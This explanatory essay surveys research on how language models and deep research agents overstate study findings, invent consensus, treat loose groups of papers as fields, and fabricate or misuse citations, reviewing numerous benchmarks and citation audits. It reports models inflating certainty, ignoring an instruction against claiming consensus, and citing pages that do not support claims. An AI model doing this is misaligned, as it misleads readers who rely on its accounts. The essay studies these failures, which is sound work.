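Deep research agents work for much longer than a chatbot answering one question, and they can look for evidence that a subject exists. But their instructions may discourage them from reporting that it doesn't. The agent in *Dr.Credit* (2026) has to produce a complete report with at least two headings. *DAGent* (2026) instructs its agent never to give up and to "assume a discoverable answer exists". Both prompts also require evidence for claims, but neither covers the case where the right result is a short note saying there is no such field.

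Some tests also penalise an agent for asking questions. *LifeSearch* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes asked a follow-up question before writing. The test had no user to reply, so the agent could stop without producing a report to score, which the researchers classed as a failure. An agent that asked whether "checking fatigue" was a recognised field or just a convenient title could fail in the same way, although a human editor would welcome the question.

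*From Intent to Evidence* (2026) describes a closer test of the assigned-title problem, in which agents have to interpret the "core arguments" of a report that doesn't exist, such as one from Goldman Sachs on quantum encryption in farm irrigation. Another task is about a feature that at most one of several reports contains, so the agent has to reject the connection assumed in the question. This resembles the checking-fatigue case, in which only group 1 uses the name but a title could lead the model to apply that name to everyone.

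False premises can also appear partway through a task. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) gives search agents multi-step questions whose early steps are true and lead naturally to a false one. An overview could make a similar mistake if it began with real experiments and then moved on to how the resulting "field" had developed.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied false conclusions that came from documents instead of from the question. It tested whether three research agents would adopt the conclusions of 5,933 misleading documents, made for the study, in their reports. Other models consistently recognised the documents as misleading when checking them separately, but the agents could still adopt the false conclusions during a long investigation. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. As with the two kinds of question in PhantomBench,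 a model that can spot an error when asked to look for it may still repeat the error while doing something else.

### How is a loose group of papers different from an invented name?

PhantomBench tested models with short questions and no search, whereas a reference article is long and usually has sources. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often declined to explain the names the two had invented, probably because the search found nothing. PhantomBench's rates are therefore probably too high for a chatbot that searches first, at least for names nobody has used.

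"Checking fatigue" isn't one of those names. A search for it would find group 1's two papers, and probably the other three, since they cover the same topic. The model would have plenty of accurate material for an article, and the results could make the title look more legitimate than it is. But if the model noticed that three of the papers never use the name, the title could look less legitimate.

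The two cases also need different answers. A model should decline to describe "entermolecule chemistry", because everything it says about the subject is made up. But most of what it says about the five papers could be true, and declining would deprive the reader of a useful summary. Even asking the model "Does checking fatigue exist?" might not help, because "yes" is a reasonable answer if the term refers to the effect that group 1 named. One would have to ask whether researchers treat the five papers as one field.

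## Do models turn a few findings into a general view?

An article on checking fatigue has to report the research findings as well as name the topic. A model can overstate those findings without using the word "field", by turning "this study found" into "research shows" and then into "researchers agree". Several experiments have measured how often models state a single study's result more broadly than the study did. There is much less evidence on whether models invent agreement among many studies.

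### How does a claim widen?

Suppose paper A reports a trial with 80 office workers. Each sentence in the table makes a small change to the one above it.

| Change | Sentence |
|---|---|
| None | Most of the 80 office workers in our trial checked fewer chatbot answers after six weeks. |
| Drop the population | Most people checked fewer chatbot answers after six weeks. |
| Move to the present tense | Most people check fewer chatbot answers after six weeks. |
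| Drop "most" and the time limit | People check fewer chatbot answers over time. |
| Credit the claim to research | Research shows that people check fewer chatbot answers over time. |
| Credit the claim to researchers | Researchers agree that people check fewer chatbot answers over time. |

"People check fewer chatbot answers over time" is a generic, which means a statement about a whole class that doesn't specify how many of its members it covers. "Children like sweets", for example, could mean that some, most or all children do. Many generics are still good science, such as "Smoking causes lung cancer", which an enormous amount of evidence supports. But readers can't tell from a generic's wording whether it is based on one trial or a thousand.

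The first four sentences are about people who use chatbots, so more trials could justify even the broadest of them. "Research shows" also suggests that several studies exist. "Researchers agree" is a claim about researchers rather than chatbot users, which is why Wikipedia's rule on consensus claims requires a source that directly reports the agreement.

### How often do models widen a study's conclusions?

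Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Some also summarised 100 full medical articles. Using several prompts and repeated runs, they collected 4,900 summaries.

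Two people coded the conclusions of every text as either restricted or generalised. A conclusion was generalised if it did at least one of these things:

- It stated the result as a generic.
- It stated the result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action, such as using a treatment.

A third person, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and largely agreed with the others.

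The main score was the percentage of summaries with a generalised conclusion minus the percentage of original abstracts with one. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. When given a plain request to summarise them, DeepSeek produced 46 summaries with one, for a score of 26%. With a different prompt, Llama 3.3 70B produced 93, for a score of 73%. These were the lowest and highest scores among the three models, and ChatGPT-4o's scores fell between them.

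Some of the changes behind these scores are slight. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed "was" to "is". Other changes matter more. A trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the dose, the placebo and the time limit. Both summaries are coded as generalised, so the scores show how often models widened a claim but give little indication of how far.

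Summaries by six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the abstracts to have a generalised conclusion, but those by GPT-3.5 Turbo and all three versions of Claude were not. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o.

### How did the models compare with people?

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise research for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. The models' summaries were also more generalised than the experts' (odds ratio 4.85).

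The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. For example, 20 of the medical abstracts were generalised and 80 were restricted, so their odds of being generalised were 20 / 80 = 0.25. For the summaries Llama 3.3 wrote in response to the plain request, the odds were 89 / 11, or about 8.1. The odds ratio is 8.1 / 0.25, or about 32, although the number of generalised texts rose only about four and a half times, from 20 to 89.

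If half the experts' summaries had been generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 83% of the models' were. Peters and Chin-Yee's phrase "nearly five times more likely" is easy to misread as saying that models produced five times as many generalised summaries. The 95% interval runs from 3.06 to 7.70, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but even the low end is far above 1, which would mean no difference.

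The comparison is only with experts who were writing for other experts, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that other writers, such as university press offices, might exaggerate more.

The choice of medical texts also matters. Of all 200 abstracts, 108 had a generalised conclusion. Only 20 of those were medical, so the other 88 must have been among the 100 from general science journals. Four older models summarised both kinds, and 83 to 91 of their summaries of the science abstracts had a generalised conclusion, about the same as the abstracts themselves. Medical journals require unusually cautious wording, which leaves a model more room to generalise. The six newer models summarised only medical abstracts, so the highest scores may not apply to fields where authors already generalise.

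### Does it help to ask for accuracy?

One prompt told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, but it raised the odds of a generalised conclusion to 1.90 times those for the plain request. DeepSeek's count on the medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, as its count fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might produce it, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this.

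A more specific instruction seems to work better. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase 397 published findings and to rewrite them as newspaper reports. They measured changes in certainty, such as "may cause" becoming "causes", which are related to changes in scope but distinct from them. Across the models, 50.6% of paraphrases changed the certainty of the original. This fell to 40.1% when the prompt told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original's certainty. When told to preserve certainty, models still got many sentences wrong, but their errors no longer leaned one way, and they lowered certainty about as often as they raised it.

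The two studies also had different results for temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer generalised conclusions at a temperature of 0, where the model nearly always picks the likeliest word. Belem and colleagues found more distortion at 0, mostly towards greater certainty. The studies used different models and tasks, so a user can't rely on changing the temperature to help.

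### Do newer models still do it?

Belem and colleagues provide the best evidence on models from 2026, although they didn't repeat the earlier experiment. On the scientific findings, three of their five main models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two were roughly balanced. They then gave larger models the newspaper task:

| Model | Changed certainty | Raised certainty |
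|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% |

GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it, so not every model tends to raise it. Claude's good record didn't extend to this task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, changed certainty in 74.8% of its newspaper versions, perhaps partly because the task invites journalistic phrasing.

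GPT-5.4-mini judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain. On a sample, its judgements matched the average human opinion better than a typical human annotator's did, but the annotators agreed with one another only weakly. In another test, on 500 whole abstracts, the five main models raised the certainty of claims 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues call that result initial evidence because they haven't fully checked this version of the judge against human judgements.

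Grawitch's newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science* describes an informal check of Peters and Chin-Yee's prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models did not reliably produce the same kinds of generalisation. Grawitch used only one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, and presents the result as an anecdote. Models may also be less likely to overgeneralise a paper that is about overgeneralisation.

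### Who reads generics broadly?

A model can also mislead readers by copying a generic faithfully, if they understand it differently from the scientist who wrote it. To investigate this, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine, to rate research conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version and a hedged version, and each participant saw one version. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did the same task 50 times each.

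Psychologists rated how widely a generic applied about 0.3 points lower than laypeople did on a five-point scale, and biomedical researchers rated it about 0.5 points lower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were about 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were about 0.5 points higher. The gap was larger for credibility. ChatGPT-5 rated generics a full point more credible than laypeople did, while the psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them slightly less credible.

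Peters and colleagues also asked which wording best reports a statistically significant result of medium size. Among people, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the plain generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, explaining in one answer that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek mostly chose "This study suggests", as people did.

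These ratings aren't evidence that a model believes anything, as the researchers stress, and fifty runs of one chatbot are not like fifty people. But the preference for plain generics fits the way ChatGPT models wrote summaries in the earlier experiment. It also means a scientist's generic can be broadened twice, first when a model judges how far it applies and again when a layperson reads the result.

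### Is generalising part of a summary's job?

Grawitch argues that summaries are meant to do much of this widening. An abstract is the most cautious part of a paper, and the discussion section usually goes further because readers want to know what the results mean. On this view, Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether models kept to the abstract's wording but didn't show that the wider claims were unreasonable.

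Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this. They write that some generalisation is necessary in science, and they didn't judge whether the conclusions in the original texts were warranted. They reply that someone who asks for a summary of a text should get the claims that text makes.

Summaries probably don't need to widen claims to be useful, since the experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* didn't do so to any significant degree. Belem and colleagues also compared the models' newspaper versions with real news reports of the same findings. The real reports changed the certainty of 23.9% of the findings, while the five main models changed 44.3% to 75.3%. Journalists may have had more context than the models, so the comparison isn't controlled, but in both genres people kept closer to the original than most models did.

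Grawitch's argument is more persuasive for a reference article than for a summary of one paper. An article on statins can draw on large reviews, so the general claim "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" is justified, and it is better than a list of trials with their dates and doses. But an overview of an obscure subject may have only one or two papers behind each sentence, and then the same style gives a false impression. The argument also doesn't justify writing "researchers agree", which is a claim about opinions, not results.

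### What do models do when studies disagree?

A model that overlooks disagreement could report a consensus by accident. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), using 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose volunteers assess medical evidence. They gave 24 models the studies behind each review and asked whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different. Models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or that there wasn't enough data.

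Of the 24 models tested, all now old, DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of 284 questions. It matched them 92.45% of the time when every study, taken alone, pointed to the reviewers' answer, and 41.21% of the time when none did. Across the models, performance was worst where the reviewers had called an effect uncertain, because models tended to choose a definite answer instead. Telling them to consider the quality of each study didn't remove the pattern. This suggests that the models relied too heavily on what individual studies reported and didn't discount weak studies enough.

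Newer models can make the opposite mistake. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts. Some sets of abstracts really conflicted. For example, some studies found that the hormone ANP stimulates renin release in rats, and others found that ANP inhibits it.

When asked to classify the evidence, the models often understated conflicts. On average, they labelled 34.9% of real conflicts as differences that the studies' conditions could explain. They also labelled 29.7% of the explainable differences as no conflict.

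But when the models had to answer the question, few of them picked a side too readily. The researchers told them that the conflict was real and that they should choose the better-supported conclusion. An automated check of 5,376 failed answers found that 69.16% failed because the model wouldn't commit to a main conclusion. This counted as a failure because the test's reviewers had kept only conflicts with one clearly stronger side. In an encyclopedia article, laying out both sides without choosing would often be acceptable, and it wouldn't invent a consensus.

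Familiar beliefs may affect which findings a model treats as conflicting. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) built logic puzzles in which no answer could satisfy every constraint, but one answer satisfied more than another. Claude Opus 5 found the better answer in 96% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 90%. When the researchers rewrote the constraints as reports from different laboratories, Claude Opus 5 often preferred the answer that matched expected biology, even though it satisfied fewer constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no statistically significant change. If this happens with ordinary literature, an overview could favour the textbook view even when newer findings support a different one.

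A writer can also create an impression of agreement by leaving one side out. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested deep research agents and a web-search version of GPT-5, as of August 2025, on 168 questions about public controversies. Depending on the system, 54.7% to 94.8% of answers gave only one side. Fewer than 20% were both one-sided and worded with the highest level of confidence, so counting words like "clearly" or "undoubtedly" would miss most of the one-sided answers. Presupposition is again part of the problem, because some questions invited one side, such as one asking why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels.

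### Do models invent agreement among researchers?

The most direct evidence comes from meteorology. A Spanish plume is a weather pattern that can bring severe thunderstorms to western Europe. Specialists had already reviewed 102 articles that use the term. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave the same articles to NotebookLM, Codex running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5. Each tool wrote an overview under ten themes, including "areas of agreement". The prompt included an instruction not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

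Two specialists scored the overviews without knowing which tool had written each one, and found them largely accurate but short on insight. But all three tools described areas of agreement more confidently than the articles justified. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus" despite the instruction. One specialist said the tools' language was uncharacteristically strong on this theme.

This is close to the fault in the checking-fatigue overview, and it happened with real sources, current models and an explicit warning. But the test was small, with three overviews of one literature and two reviewers, one of whom had led the original review. It included no human-written overview for comparison, and the researchers didn't count the overstated sentences. The theme also implied that the articles agreed about something, although another theme covered disagreements and uncertainty.

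It is also unclear how much agreement there really was. Measuring invented consensus properly would require asking the researchers in a field what they think and comparing their answers with a model's account of them, which none of the studies described here did. Wikipedia's editors have collected examples in which one or two sources become "several publications" or "scholars", but these show only that such sentences occur, not how often.

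In the same overviews, two of the tools used invented or altered terms for what meteorologists call "underrunning", in which warm, moist air flows out from beneath a layer that had held it down. These terms included "undercutting" and "edge-of-lid escape", and a newcomer would have no reason to suspect that they weren't the usual ones.

In a separate task, the tools judged how relevant each article was to the subject. All three correctly identified the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in substance. The other 84 only mention it in passing, but the tools classified between 40% and 79% of those as substantial too. A model that mistakes mentions for studies will greatly overestimate how much research supports a view.

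*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that a synthesis has to distinguish "consensus from repetition", and independent evidence from repeated citation of one result. Group 1's two papers on checking fatigue might not be independent evidence if both analysed the same 80 office workers. Ten later papers that mentioned the result in their introductions would add ten citations but no new evidence.

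## Do the cited works exist, and do they support the claim?

Someone who doubts an overview will probably start by checking its citations. There are three separate tests to apply:

1. The existence test: does the cited work exist?
2. The sentence test: does the work support the sentence that cites it?
3. The grouping test: does any published source treat the works under a heading as the field, school or line of research that the overview presents?

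A fabricated citation, which aarontay (2025) calls a "ghost reference" in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, fails the existence test. An unsupported citation leads to a real work but fails the sentence test, a fault aarontay calls "citation unfaithfulness". Neither term covers failing the grouping test.

Suppose a model writes these sentences under the heading "The checking-fatigue school":

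- Group 1 found that people checked fewer chatbot answers over time (papers A and B).
- Group 2 found the same decline in one study and no change in another (papers C and D).
- Group 3 studied whether people check chatbot answers but did not measure change over time (paper E).

All five papers exist, and each supports the sentence that cites it. But the heading presents three unconnected groups as a school, which no source supports. The heading has no citation, so someone who checks only the citations will find nothing wrong.

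A program can run the existence test by searching databases for a title. The sentence test requires someone to read the cited work, and the grouping test requires them to look for a review or other evidence about the whole field. Researchers have run the existence test on more than a hundred million references and the sentence test on thousands of citations, but none of the audits below included the grouping test.

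The audits cover three kinds of text, so their rates aren't comparable. In published papers, people chose most of the references and had a chance to remove bad ones. Raw model output is what a model writes from memory, before anyone checks it. In search-based reports, a model cites web pages it has just retrieved, so the pages usually exist.

### How often do published papers cite works that don't exist?

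Maxim Topaz and colleagues published the best-known audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) gives its exact figures. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of subjects. Two smaller audits looked at conferences and journals in single fields. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered computational linguistics, and *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a February 2027 conference, covered computing education.

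| Audit | Papers | References | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 2,471,758 in biomedicine, January 2023 to February 2026 | 97.1 million checked | 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | About 2.5 million in four archives, 2020 to 2025 | 111 million | An estimated 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 in computational linguistics, 2024 and 2025 | 741,656 | 295 papers with at least one fabricated reference |
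| Denny and colleagues | 5,225 in computing education, 2021 to April 2026 | 113,588 | 30 fabricated references in 14 papers |

Topaz and colleagues checked references in papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, but only references with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. A program looked up each identifier and compared the record with the reference as printed. If the two differed, it searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed a reference as fabricated if none of these had the title, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another identifier.

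Only about one in 24,000 of the references checked was fabricated, but the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, perhaps partly because reviews cite more works. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were fabricated, and these fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

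About 91% of the references that the program classed as fabricated really were, but Topaz and colleagues did not estimate how many fabricated references it missed. It probably missed many, because an invented work has no PubMed identifier of its own. The researchers also couldn't tell who or what had invented the references. Possible causes include language models and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

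Zhao and colleagues searched databases by title instead of relying on identifiers. They checked every reference in a 10% sample of PubMed Central papers and in three archives where researchers post papers before peer review (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN). Some titles always fail to match because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. The share that failed was fairly stable until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the researchers used that share as a baseline and counted only the increase above it as fabricated. For example, if 1% of references had failed every year before ChatGPT and 1.3% failed in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.3%. This method estimates the rate for a whole archive but can't identify which references are fabricated.

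By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. The total for 2025 assumes these trends continued to the end of the year. Most of the increase came from papers with a small share of unmatched references, which suggests authors mixed a few invented references with real ones. The researchers also traced 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to their published versions. After peer review, 85.3% of the references estimated to be fabricated were still there.

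Both audits include PubMed Central, but their results differ greatly. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025. At an average of about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of checked references, or a twentieth of the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for August. Much of the gap probably comes from the references without identifiers.

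In computational linguistics, Sakai and colleagues found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, or about 0.3% and 2.6% of papers. They mainly checked references to papers in their own field or on arXiv, and they stopped checking a paper once they found one fabrication, so they counted affected papers rather than fabricated references. In 2026, the organisers of the ACL conference found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers.

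Denny and colleagues found no fabricated references in computing education before 2025. The field's largest conference had 3 in 2025 and 17 in 2026. Of the 30 they found in total, 13 were entirely invented and 17 combined a real paper's title with at least some false authors. One gave the correct title, conference and identifier of a paper about AI code generation but credited it to three prominent researchers who hadn't written it. Someone who checked only the title would miss the error. The true number is probably higher, because they checked only 464 suspicious references by hand.

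### How did 17% become 0.14%?

In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 recent surveys of language-model research led to no identifiable work. A reader, Rafał Wrona, asked how that figure fitted the paper's breakdown of errors, which led İlter to re-examine the whole audit. In November he replaced the figure with 0.14%. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), explains how the mistake arose.

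The first audit extracted its references from PDF files. A PDF stores where characters appear on a page, and software that turns it back into text can lose spaces or join unrelated lines. This caused several kinds of error:

- Many references give a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, followed by a web address. When the space between them disappeared, the program read the DOI and the start of the address as one long identifier. The lookup failed, and the program labelled the identifier a hallucination.
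- The program cut some identifiers short, so those lookups failed too.
- Titles that had lost their spaces no longer matched the titles in databases.
- The program treated pieces of tables and captions as references and then couldn't find them.

The program classed 939 of 5,514 citations as "phantoms", which gives the 17%. When İlter compared them with the surveys' reference lists, 731 matched an entry and 208 did not, but none of the 939 was a fabricated reference.

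The extraction had also failed completely for 16 of the 50 surveys, which contained a third of all the references. Nine of the fabricated references that İlter later found were in those surveys. The first audit had therefore wrongly flagged hundreds of real works and missed every fabricated one.

For the second audit, İlter took 9,281 references from the papers' source files, including 9,012 to scholarly works that he could check. A program verified 8,645 of these, and İlter reviewed 326 doubtful entries with help from the AI model Claude. He judged 13 to be fabricated, which is 0.14% of the 9,012 (95% interval 0.08% to 0.25%). Eleven of the 13 were in two surveys. He couldn't resolve four other cases, and if all four were fabricated, the rate would be 0.19%. No second person checked his verdicts.

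Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. For example, a survey cited the paper on Self-Refine, a method in which a model improves its own answers. The citation had the correct identifier, but its authors were invented and its title had "with GPT-4" added. The identifier leads to the real paper, so the reference would pass a simple check.

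Other audits face the same extraction problem but have ways to limit its effect. Sakai and colleagues also worked from PDFs, and their program flagged 2,950 papers, or 16.5% of the total. They checked the flagged papers by hand and confirmed 295, a tenth of them. Zhao and colleagues extracted some of their references from PDFs too, but their baseline removes extraction errors as long as these are equally common each year.

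### Can software find fabricated references?

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found problems such as invented works, wrong authors or incorrect identifiers in 33 of them.

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
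|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but wrongly flagged half of the sound references. A third of the references in this test had problems, a far higher share than in most published papers. In a list of 1,000 references with one or two fabrications, about the rate in İlter's surveys, a tool with RefChecker's error rates would wrongly flag roughly 500. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, and some of the errors occurred because the tools misread PDFs. Still, Badalova and Mayr are right to recommend the tools only for a first screening.

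*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a different kind of check, which compares citations across models. Among 69,557 citations from ten models, those given by at least three models were accurate 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% without that requirement. This works because a real paper appears in the training text of many models, while each model usually invents different works. The method is much less useful for testing a grouping, because the models' categories in TaxoBench resembled one another more than they resembled the experts' categories.

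### Is fabrication commoner on thinly studied subjects?

An invented field will usually be an obscure subject, so it matters whether models fabricate more references when there is little research to cite. The evidence comes from raw model output, where fabrication rates are far higher than in published papers. Zhao and colleagues summarise experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models fabricated 19.9% to 91.4% of the citations.

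The best comparison is by Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o to write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one general and one on digital treatments, with at least 20 citations in each review. The researchers searched for all 176 citations by hand.

| Disorder | Amount of research | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, specialised review | Fabricated, both |
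|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | Large | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | Moderate | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | Small | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

Fabrication was much rarer for depression than for the less studied disorders, but it didn't rise steadily as the literature got smaller. Narrower questions didn't always increase it either. The specialised review had more fabrication than the general review for binge eating disorder, but less for body dysmorphic disorder.

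The request for 20 citations may have contributed. Researchers had run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression but only about a dozen for binge eating disorder, so GPT-4o could easily have run out of trials to cite. The 176 citations are also a smaller sample than they seem, because they came from only six texts by one model. A second review on the same subject might have had quite a different rate.

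Volk, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *How generative artificial intelligence portrays science*, found that ChatGPT rarely fabricated references on familiar subjects. In October 2023 they asked it the same 29 questions in 40 simulated interviews. It gave 664 references, of which 4 (0.6%) did not exist. The three questions that requested references were about science communication, genetically modified food and astrology. The researchers suggest that fabrication was rare because knowledge on these subjects was already settled and freely available, but they add that they "can only speculate". *New sources of inaccuracy?* likewise calls the result "episodic evidence" that models do better on such subjects.

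Volk and colleagues included no obscure subjects for comparison. Their interviews repeated the same questions and got nearly identical answers, so many of the 664 references were probably to the same well-known reports. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested questions from neurocritical care, a small medical specialty, and more than a quarter of the references matched no real publication. This fits the same pattern, but the models and questions were different, so the difference from ChatGPT's 0.6% can't be attributed to obscurity alone.

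Together, these studies make it likely that a model without search fabricates references more often on thinly studied subjects. But the references for an invented grouping may still be real. In the checking-fatigue example, the user supplies five real papers, so the model doesn't need to make any up.

### How often do search-based reports misuse real sources?

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents on 130 research questions. A program extracted each citation from the models' reports, retrieved the cited page and checked whether the link worked. A judging model then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each check for seven of the models.

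| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

All of GPT-5.4's citations linked to working pages, and 94% linked to relevant ones, but fewer than half supported their claims. A quick look at the sources would therefore make the citations seem much more reliable than they were. Stronger models have since replaced the models tested, so current rates may be better.

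When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of times two of the models could use their search tools from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still generally worked, and the sources were generally on topic. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too much material, and STORM's reviewers had a similar complaint.

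These support rates may be somewhat too low. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left it uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage also counted for all the uncited sentences before it, even if it was meant only for the last one. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, a small sample for 14 models.

Other tests gave different figures. On DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of 100 research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same set, but none of the models they tested reached 78%. The best system scored 65% for citation quality on DRACO, a 2026 test based on real users' requests, and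 the best system in Wang and colleagues' test of Wikipedia-style articles had a similar score. The tests used different models and judged support differently, so these figures can't show whether agents improved between 2025 and 2026. But in most of the tests, unsupported citations were common even in the best system's reports.

Nobody has measured the rate of unsupported citations in published papers on the scale of the fabrication audits, so the following comparisons are expert judgements. Zhao and colleagues describe unsupported citations as more common than fabricated ones and harder to detect. Price (2026) reports that Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics, likewise called inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations the "bigger and more important problem" when commenting on the *Lancet* audit.

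Checking whether sources support each sentence could catch some invented groupings. Suppose a report begins, "Checking fatigue is an established field", and its next sentence cites paper A. Onweller and colleagues' program would check both sentences against paper A, and the judge should reject the first because paper A has no information about a field. However, the judge also accepts claims that are "consistent" with a source, so it might approve the sentence because the name appears in paper A. If the judge did reject it, the error would count the same as a wrong date.

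A test can also discard a sentence about an established field before checking it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a way to find which part of a deep research system introduced a citation mistake, such as the part that takes notes or the part that writes the report. The method samples sentences from each part's output and has a model discard any that don't need a citation. The model could easily discard an opening line about an established field as background.

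## Can an invented grouping become accepted through repetition?

If other writers copy an invented grouping from an overview, later readers and models will find several pages that seem to support it. Scholars made unfounded claims seem authoritative in a similar way long before language models existed, and researchers have traced in detail how this happened.

### How did a contested claim turn into a fact?

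Beta amyloid is a protein best known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers came to believe that it also builds up in the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and damages them. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied how this belief had spread. His method had three steps:

1. He searched PubMed for English-language papers that might discuss the protein or its precursors together with muscle disease. This gave 766 papers, of which 242 addressed the claim.
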